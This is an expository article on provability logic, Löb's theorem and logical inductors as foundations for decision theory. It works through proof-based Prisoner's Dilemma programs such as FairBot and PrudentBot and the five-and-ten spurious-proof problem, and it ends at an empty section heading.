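# Provability logic and logical inductors as foundations for decision theory

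## Proof, provability and uncertainty about logic

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among the actions open to it. In most textbook problems, the agent is separate from the world it acts on. A smaller literature treats agents that must reason about themselves because their world contains a copy of them, a predictor of them, or another agent that has read their program. Researchers in this area have relied on two mathematical tools, provability logic and logical inductors. Provability logic is the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and it describes agents that act on what they can prove. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve those probabilities over time.

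### Programs that predict each other

Suppose two agents are computer programs with access to each other's code, and each tries to predict what the other will do before it acts. The obvious method is to run the other's code. But the first program then runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so no call ever returns. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, name this regress among the obstacles that led them to provability logic. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that a simulating program can escape the regress by acting without simulation a small fraction of the time.

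The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with no later round in which to reward or punish. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), but if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

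There is an old argument for cooperating all the same. Barasz and colleagues quote it from J. V. Howard, whose 1988 paper supplies the payoffs of 2 and 1. Two fully rational players who know everything about their situation, including each other's rationality, will reach the same answer, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The only live possibilities are therefore 2 each and 1 each, and a rational player should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Whether similarity of mind is enough to support it is controversial, and in any case the argument gives no guidance against an opponent who thinks differently. The economist Ken Binmore pressed that last point in the 1980s. He also suggested a way to make the question exact: model the players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before play. (Binmore himself thought cooperation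 in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.)

Games like this, in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before acting, are called open-source games. R. Preston McAfee and later Howard each found a program that cooperates in this game without risk, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It can make this comparison by quining, a standard trick by which a program reconstructs its own text. Two identical CliqueBots get 2 each. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. No one can gain by submitting a different program against it, because CliqueBot defects against every other program, which then gets at most 1. A pair of identical CliqueBots is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing which code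 to submit, as Moshe Tennenholtz observed in 2004.

This arrangement breaks easily. If one copy contains an extra comment, the two programs defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other even though they followed the same rule. A list of acceptable opponents helps a little, but then the programmers must foresee one another's programs, and the program itself does none of the reasoning. A better program would respond to its opponent's behavior, however the opponent was written. The leading example is FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Working out what such a program does requires knowing which proofs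 exist, including proofs about proofs.

### "PA proves A" and □A

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. It can express facts about programs because numbers can encode program texts and computations, so "program X cooperates with program Y" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. Numbers can also encode proofs, which are finite strings of symbols. PA can therefore express the statement that some number encodes a valid PA proof of the sentence A. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □A.

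Levine sets out a distinction that everything below depends on. "PA proves A", written PA ⊢ A, is a claim we make from outside PA that a proof of A exists. □A is a sentence in PA's language, which PA may or may not prove and which can form part of longer sentences such as □A → B or ¬□A. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A as well, since PA can verify the particular proof. But when PA does not prove A, it does not follow that PA ⊢ ¬□A. For example, PA proves that DefectBot, the program that always defects, defects. Anyone who trusts PA concludes that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Löb's theorem explains why PA cannot prove that conclusion.

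The logician Martin Löb isolated three properties of □, now called the Löb conditions:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

Provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, is what remains when one keeps □ and the connectives of propositional logic ("and", "or", "not", "if … then") and drops the rest of arithmetic, quantifiers included. Its axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them, are all propositional tautologies together with every formula of these two forms:

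- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules: B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem of GL, then so is □A. The third Löb condition is not listed as an axiom because it can be derived from the rest of GL. GL also omits □A → A, which in the logic of knowledge means "what is known is true", because adding it would make GL inconsistent.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that these few principles capture everything PA can prove, in propositional terms, about its own provability. Together with the easier converse, his completeness theorem implies that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "PA proves". This is useful in practice because an algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's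 length, while no algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence. *A primer on provability logic*, a research post for people working on these agents, notes that one need not memorise the axioms, because an argument that PA proves every instance of a formula also shows that GL proves the formula.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA. PA does not prove it, so it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The equivalence does not obviously settle the question, since it is consistent with H being either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb answered Henkin's question in 1955 with a more general result.

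**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Henkin's sentence satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem by construction, so PA proves it. The proof of the theorem needs the three Löb conditions and Gödel's diagonal lemma, which allows a sentence of arithmetic to refer to itself. Suppose that PA ⊢ □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A). In words, B amounts to "if PA proves me, then A".
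2. Take the left-to-right half, B → (□B → A). PA proves it, so by condition 1 PA proves that it is provable. Two uses of condition 2 distribute the □ and give PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
3. Condition 3 gives PA ⊢ □B → □□B. Combined with step 2, this yields PA ⊢ □B → □A.
4. The hypothesis was PA ⊢ □A → A. Hence PA ⊢ □B → A.
5. But □B → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. Hence PA ⊢ B.
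6. By condition 1, PA ⊢ □B. With step 4, PA ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it proves anyway, where the conditional adds nothing. This is surprising because every theorem of PA is true, so the conditional is true for every A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, then PA proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

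This explains why PA cannot prove that it has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". PA refutes that sentence, so the sentence is equivalent to ⊥ in PA, and proving that it has no proof would mean proving ¬□⊥. The slightly stronger system PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

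Many papers on agents of this kind come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and outsiders have wondered why they keep citing Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. Patrick LaVictoire answered this question in a technical note that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. The theorem is the clearest example of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. It prevents an agent from proving in general that its own proofs are reliable. It also makes it possible to prove statements that seem unprovable, because if the problem can be set up so that PA proves □A → A, then PA also proves A.

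### Fixed points

When programs act on proofs about each other, the description of what they do is circular. The sentence p, "this program cooperates", is equivalent to some formula φ(p) that itself contains p. Such a definition may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or many, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge encountered this problem in an earlier attempt to base cooperation on fixed points. Barasz and colleagues remark that many interesting cases in that approach have several fixed points or none.

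Provability logic has a condition that excludes both failures. A formula is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p lies inside the scope of a □. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not.

**Modal fixed-point theorem.** If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ, containing only variables of φ other than p, such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent in GL.

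Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in 1975, and algorithms can compute ψ. For p ↔ ¬□p, Gödel's case, the solution is ¬□⊥, so the sentence that denies its own provability is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. For p ↔ □p, Henkin's case, the solution is ⊤, a tautology. The theorem extends to several equations in several unknowns, which is the form that two programs produce. Barasz and colleagues also extend uniqueness to arithmetic by showing that if two sentences of PA satisfy the same modalized equation, PA proves them equivalent. The equations alone therefore determine what such programs do, whatever language the programmers used, so the programs avoid CliqueBot's weakness.

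### Evaluating a sentence level by level

A fixed point computed in this way, if no variables remain in it, is a combination of □, ⊥ and connectives, and someone still has to find out whether it is true. Nobody needs to search for proofs to do so. In the possible-worlds reading of modal logic, □A holds at a world when A holds at every world visible from it. For sentences without variables a single row of worlds is enough, the row that appears in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each see all the lower ones and nothing else. The rule is then:

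□A is true at level n exactly when A is true at every level below n.

Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □ statement holds there, even □⊥. One can picture it as the situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. One then evaluates statements at the higher levels, working upwards from level 0.

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
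| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | true |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |

The value at which a sentence settles is its truth value in arithmetic, given that PA proves nothing false. A sentence is provable in PA only if it is true at every level. The same condition applies to PA+1 ignoring level 0, and to PA+2 ignoring levels 0 and 1. The sentence in the second row, that PA is consistent, is true but unprovable in PA because it is false at level 0. The first and last rows have the same values because PA proves its own consistency if and only if PA is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

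The values always settle quickly. A □ statement is true at a level when the statement inside the box is true at every lower level. Moving up a level only adds to the levels that must be checked, so a □ statement can change value only once, from true to false. If all the □ statements in a sentence keep their values from one level to the next, they keep them at every later level. A sentence with three boxes has therefore settled by level 3 at the latest. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* uses a similar bound, based on the number of boxes, to calculate fixed points.

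The method works directly on circular definitions, because in a modalized equation the value of p at one level depends only on lower levels. One example is a pair of programs from *Modal combat*, a page of the online encyclopedia Arbital. The first cooperates if PA proves that the second cooperates. The second cooperates unless PA proves that the first does. If p means "the first cooperates" and q means "the second cooperates", the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

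| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □q | true | false | false | false |
| q ↔ ¬□p | false | false | true | true |

At level 0, □p and □q both hold, so p is true and q is false. At level 1, □q fails because q was false at level 0, and □p still holds because p was true there, so p and q are both false. At level 2, □p also fails because p was false at level 1, so q becomes true. Both values stay the same at all higher levels, so the first program defects and the second cooperates. The first defects because PA cannot prove the true statement that the second cooperates.

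### Logical uncertainty

The discussion so far has depended on whether a proof exists. An agent that must act before it finishes searching for one does not yet know whether it does. As Levine argues, an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence in what the program will do before finding any proof.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth mathematics has already fixed but nobody has yet worked out. People often assign probabilities to such statements. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though the definition of π determines the digit and only a lack of computing power keeps them from finding it. Similarly, before trying any divisors, one may give a large number N a probability of about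 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number.

Ordinary Bayesian probability cannot represent these degrees of belief. Under its rules, equivalent statements have the same probability and a tautology has probability 1. If the axioms of PA also have probability 1, then so does every theorem of PA, because given those axioms it is equivalent to a tautology. One of the ten statements about the distant digit of π is a theorem and the other nine are refutable, so the theorem must get probability 1 and the rest 0, which rules out the sensible answer of 1/10 each. According to Yuan, such probabilities can still express uncertainty about statements that the axioms leave open, such as the consistency of PA. A Bayesian reasoner can learn that PA is consistent and update on it, but it cannot become more confident of a theorem by thinking longer, because on this account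 it was certain of the theorem from the start.

The usual defence of the Bayesian rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. This is true of someone who gives probability 1/10 to each possible value of the digit, but only a bookmaker who has computed the digit can find the losing bet. The rules are too strict because they require safety against every possible bookmaker, and a reasoner would have to know all of PA's theorems in advance to achieve that. Logical inductors meet a weaker requirement, which concerns only bettors with limited computing power.

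## The case for provability logic: programs that cooperate by proof

CliqueBot cooperates safely, but only with exact copies of itself. In their 2014 paper, which grew out of a MIRI workshop the year before, Barasz and colleagues tried to keep the safety without requiring identical code. Their case for provability logic rests on three claims. First, programs that act on proofs can cooperate regardless of how their opponents' code is written. Second, no opponent can exploit these programs if PA is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. Third, a mechanical procedure can determine what any two programs of the right kind will do when they meet.

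### FairBot as a program and as a formula

The two simplest players ignore the code they receive. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot responds to its opponent. Given the source code of an opponent X, it does the following:

1. Search for a PA proof that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof exists, cooperate. If none exists, defect.

The search mentions FairBot itself, which quining makes possible.

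Taken literally, this program has a flaw. When no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends, and the program never gets as far as defecting. Arbital avoids the difficulty by giving the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a search will ever succeed. Barasz and colleagues instead treat agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent is a formula with one free variable, and putting the opponent's code number in place of the variable turns it into a sentence. If the sentence is true, the agent cooperates, and if it is false, the agent defects. CooperateBot is then a formula that is true for every opponent, and DefectBot is its negation. Writing [X(Y) = C] for "X cooperates with Y" and FB for FairBot, the definition of FairBot becomes

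[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

Runnable versions of FairBot stop searching at some maximum proof length, and Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Each of two FairBots cooperates if PA proves that the other will, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem in an unpublished draft to show that they both cooperate. This is not obvious from the rule, because mutual defection seems to fit it too. If neither cooperated, one would expect PA to have no proof that either does, and so both would defect.

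Suppose FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, and let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's definition gives A ↔ □A. Like Henkin's sentence, A is equivalent to its own provability, so PA proves A.

Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that works even when the two programs differ. Let FB₁ and FB₂ be separately written FairBots, let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂", and let B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

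1. By the definitions of the programs, PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. Together these give PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of A ∧ B can extend it to a proof of A and to a proof of B, and PA can verify this. So PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

PA therefore proves both A and B, each program finds the proof about the other, and both cooperate. This part of the argument does not require PA to be sound, because the programs respond to the existence of proofs, which step 5 establishes.

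The proof of cooperation is a short, finite argument about the two programs' definitions. Neither program runs the other, and the proof does not need an endless series of statements about what one program proves about the other's proofs, so the regress that makes mutual simulation fail does not arise.

Barasz and colleagues trace FairBots' mutual cooperation, rather than mutual defection, to FairBot's design, which makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defect otherwise. Reversing the design gives a program that defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. For two copies of this program, the sentence "I defect" is equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study this program with a limit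 on proof length, under the name CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), and find the same mutual defection. With either design, it follows from Löb's theorem that two copies take whichever action the programmer has made conditional on a proof.

### Why no opponent exploits FairBot

If FairBot cooperates with some program X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0 while its opponent gets 3.

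In Levine's formulation, this argument assumes only that PA proves nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question. X may be of any length and may have been written to deceive.

The assumption that PA is consistent is necessary. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. In symbols, [FB(DB) = C] ↔ □⊥, where DB is DefectBot. So PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. We can conclude that FairBot defects only because we assume that PA is consistent.

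FairBot's safety requires a proof system whose theorems about programs are true, and consistency does not guarantee this. Consider a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. Now let its opponent be a program that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates. But PA proves no contradiction, so the opponent defects. Few mathematicians doubt that PA's theorems about programs are true, so this is a mild assumption for the original FairBot.

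### Different languages and different axioms

The proof that FB₁ and FB₂ cooperate used only the two implications in step 1, so the programs need not share a programming language, a numbering scheme or any lines of text, as long as PA can verify that each is a FairBot. FairBots written in the languages of the two original CliqueBots would cooperate.

FB₁ and FB₂ can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different systems. Barasz and colleagues observe that they do so if the two systems share a common core, a system S for which Löb's theorem holds. Both systems must prove everything S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do. A proof in S that both programs cooperate would then make both cooperate. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves that both cooperate.

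FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA+1, whose extra axiom is that PA is consistent, because both systems include PA. However, the FairBot with the false axiom has no protection against other opponents.

### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a larger class, and the case for provability logic depends on the class more than on any one member. A *modal agent* is an agent whose action is fixed by a formula of provability logic about what its opponent provably does. In full, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

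[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

Every variable of φ must lie inside a □, so a modal agent can take into account only what PA proves about its opponent's behavior toward the agent and toward certain third parties. To make "simpler" precise, Barasz and colleagues give each agent a rank. An agent of rank 0 refers to no third parties, and an agent of any higher rank refers only to agents of lower rank. CooperateBot (⊤), DefectBot (⊥) and FairBot (□p) have rank 0, where p means that the opponent cooperates with the agent.

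When two modal agents X and Z meet, each agent's action depends on what PA proves about the other, but this circularity is harmless.

1. Write p for "X cooperates with Z" and q for "Z cooperates with X". X's formula expresses p in terms of q and of Z's actions toward X's third parties. Z's formula expresses q in terms of p and of X's actions toward Z's third parties.
2. Work out the matches with third parties before the main match. The combined rank of the players is lower in each of these than in the main match, so even if they require further matches, the process ends.
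3. What remains is a pair of equations for p and q in which every unknown lies inside a □. By the modal fixed-point theorem, the pair has a solution without variables, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.
4. The real sentences "X cooperates with Z" and "Z cooperates with X" satisfy the equations too. PA therefore proves them equivalent to the solution.

Each action thus reduces to a sentence built from □, ⊥ and the connectives, and the level-by-level method determines whether that sentence is true. Nobody has to search for a proof, even though the agents are defined by proof searches that could go on forever. Barasz and colleagues (2014) describe a program that two of them, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote to compute the outcome for any two reasonably simple modal agents. The results in their paper have passed the program's checks. The general-purpose proof assistant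 HOL Light can also do this kind of work, using a procedure for GL that Bilotta, Maggesi and colleagues (2024) added. Given a formula, the procedure produces either a theorem about provability in GL or a countermodel, an arrangement of worlds in which the formula fails.

The definition also makes the independence from source code precise. Two opponents are *behaviorally equivalent* if PA proves that they act alike toward every agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent, whatever formula defines it, always treats behaviorally equivalent opponents the same way. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because adding a single comment to its opponent's source code can change its action.

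### What FairBot gets wrong

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot gets 2, but it would have gotten 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates regardless.

Cooperating with CooperateBot can seem like a virtue, but Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to imagine these programs as people. In their example, a person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, with a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. The case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, but then it would not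 be a CooperateBot. And if the host cared about the virus as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would not be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example is deliberately silly, but the reasoning holds as long as the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Someone reluctant to defect against a trusting person probably cares about that person, and the payoffs of 3 and 2 don't include this.

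To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent must consider how its opponent acts toward other agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can do both, because its formula depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action toward the agent itself. Suppose that a rank-0 agent X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. But PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X as well. X's formula therefore gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

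### PrudentBot

FairBot and CooperateBot differ in how they treat DefectBot. FairBot defects against it, and CooperateBot cooperates with it. PrudentBot uses this difference. It cooperates with an opponent X if X passes two tests, and otherwise defects:

- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Since PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, it proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥. With PB for PrudentBot, the definition is therefore

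[PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The DefectBot test can only make it defect in more cases.

The DefectBot test needs PA+1, the stronger system, because of opponents like FairBot. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it would have to prove that a search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues observe that the same holds for other opponents that search for proofs. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves in one step that FairBot defects.

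If PrudentBot ran the DefectBot test in PA, the test for FairBot would be □¬□⊥, "PA proves its own consistency", which is false from level 1 upwards. This version would defect against FairBot and, by the same calculation, against its own copy. Moving both tests up to PA+1 does not help it cooperate with its copy, because PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot would then depend on a proof search in PA+1 failing, and PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. The DefectBot test must use a stronger system than the cooperation test, and it may be stronger by more than one step. Barasz and colleagues note that using PA+n with a much larger n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

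### PrudentBot's matches, level by level

The formulas for PrudentBot's matches become short once one substitutes each opponent's definition.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, FairBot always passes the DefectBot test. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is ¬□⊥. The test is then □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which holds because the formula inside the box is a tautology. Only the cooperation test remains. With p for "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and f for "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", the equations are p ↔ □f and f ↔ □p, the same as for two FairBots.

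DefectBot passes the DefectBot test because it defects against everyone, including itself. It passes the cooperation test only if PA proves the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and this condition amounts to □⊥.

CooperateBot passes the cooperation test. It passes the DefectBot test only if PA+1 proves that it defects, which would be a contradiction. This condition is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥.

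| Sentence | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | p ↔ □f | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | f ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | false | defects |
| DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot | ⊥ | false | false | false | false | defects |
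| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | defects |
| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | ⊤ | true | true | true | true | cooperates |

In the first two rows, both sentences are true at level 0, because every □ statement is true there, so they remain true at each later level.

The level at which a row settles is also the number of extra consistency axioms needed to prove its result. PA itself proves that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that it defects against CooperateBot. At level 0, where PA is inconsistent, PrudentBot cooperates even with DefectBot, which again shows where the safety guarantee relies on soundness.

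PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥. When PrudentBot plays its own copy, the copy therefore passes the DefectBot test, as FairBot did. The cooperation test then reduces to p ↔ □p, so the two cooperate.

With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from before, the four programs score as follows. Each entry is the payoff to the program named at the left.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
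|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No program in the table scores higher than PrudentBot against any of the four opponents. This does not make it the best modal agent, because other modal agents can punish it for how it plays against third parties. Barasz and colleagues claim only that it is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to encounter, and they admit they have not formalized "expect to encounter".

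### Cooperation as an equilibrium

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* cites as an advantage of modal agents that they can do better. If one player submits the modal agent FairBot and the other submits the modal agent PrudentBot, the result is a *strong* Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of players, including both together, can make a Pareto improvement for its members by switching agents. A player who switches alone can get at most 2, because the agent it faces cannot be exploited. The two together cannot improve on the 2 each they already get, because one can get 3 only if the other gets 0.

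Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs. A player who expects the opponent to submit DefectBot gains nothing by submitting FairBot. Proof-based programs make stable cooperation possible but do not guarantee that players will reach it.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which outcome a population would reach. They used eight programs, including a FairBot with a limit on proof length, which they call DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). Programs met at random, and those that scored above the average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some populations only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The three earn the same when they meet one another, but the other two are vulnerable to newcomers. For instance, DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots.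 Against a population of DupocBots, none of the eight programs earns more than DupocBot does.

These results give some reason to expect cooperation when programs compete over time, but they depend on which programs are available. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation. Two outcomes in the original set also depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. If the assumed answer is wrong, the figure for that set is 95.9%.

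Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and they answer "no, not yet". Perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and even the versions with limited searches might need impossibly long computations. They say their theorems demonstrate that a better approach to decision theory is possible, and leave open whether it is practical. Showing that it is possible answers the old objection that superrationality works only between players who already think alike, because PA proves that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate even though they use different decision rules.

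### Machine-checked proofs

Arguments of this kind are short but easy to get wrong, because a step may be valid in PA+1 but not in PA, or valid for "PA proves A" but not for □A. Several recent projects have therefore rewritten them in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step.

The project closest to the 2014 paper is ModalAgents, which A. M. Berns published in 2026 as part of the Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations*. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability, as in the original. It therefore does not represent proof length and has no evaluator, the component that would run one program against another.

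Two other formalizations limit the proof search. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs and gives hand-written, machine-checked proofs of all 45 outcomes of their matches. An automated pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. While working on the other formalization, Duclaux and colleagues refuted an example from a 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell on games between programs. Such an error in a paper by specialists is a good reason to have a machine check the proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but this doesn't show whether a real agent could satisfy them.

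## The case for provability logic: choosing actions by proof

FairBot and PrudentBot act on proofs, but their programmers decided in advance which proof should lead to which action, and neither program's rule mentions the payoffs. A decision theory has to select the action itself, given a description of the problem and a ranking of its outcomes. For an agent that reasons by proof, the obvious rule is to find what each action provably leads to and take the one with the best result. Unless this rule is stated carefully, it fails even on a very easy decision.

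### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It has its own source code and the code of its universe, a short program U that runs the agent and pays out whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put the following agent, A, into this universe:

1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the 5, U pays x, and if A takes the 10, U pays y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
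2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search in step 1 runs for long enough, it finds something that favors the 5 and A takes it, even though U returns 5 for the 5 and 10 for the 10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A takes the 5, U returns 5, and if A takes the 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the search finds a proof with x greater than y, and A takes the 5. PA can verify this from A's code, so PA ⊢ □P → (A takes the 5).
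2. Suppose A takes the 5. Then U pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because a conditional whose "if" part is false is true whatever follows the "then". So PA ⊢ (A takes the 5) → P.
3. Steps 1 and 2 give PA ⊢ □P → P.
4. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA ⊢ P.
5. A finds a proof of P, or of another sentence that favors the 5, and takes the 5.

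No step contains a mistake, and P is true, so further thought cannot help A. The claim that U pays 0 if A takes the 10 is true only because A does not take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. Outside proof-based settings, the problem is usually called spurious counterfactuals. These are false or baseless conclusions about what an untaken action would have led to, which the agent accepts because it does not take the action.

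Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and gives an early formal example. An agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Slepnev writes that program to look only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent accepts it and gets 5 instead of 10. Checking that proofs are valid is therefore not enough to protect an agent.

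### How much depends on the search

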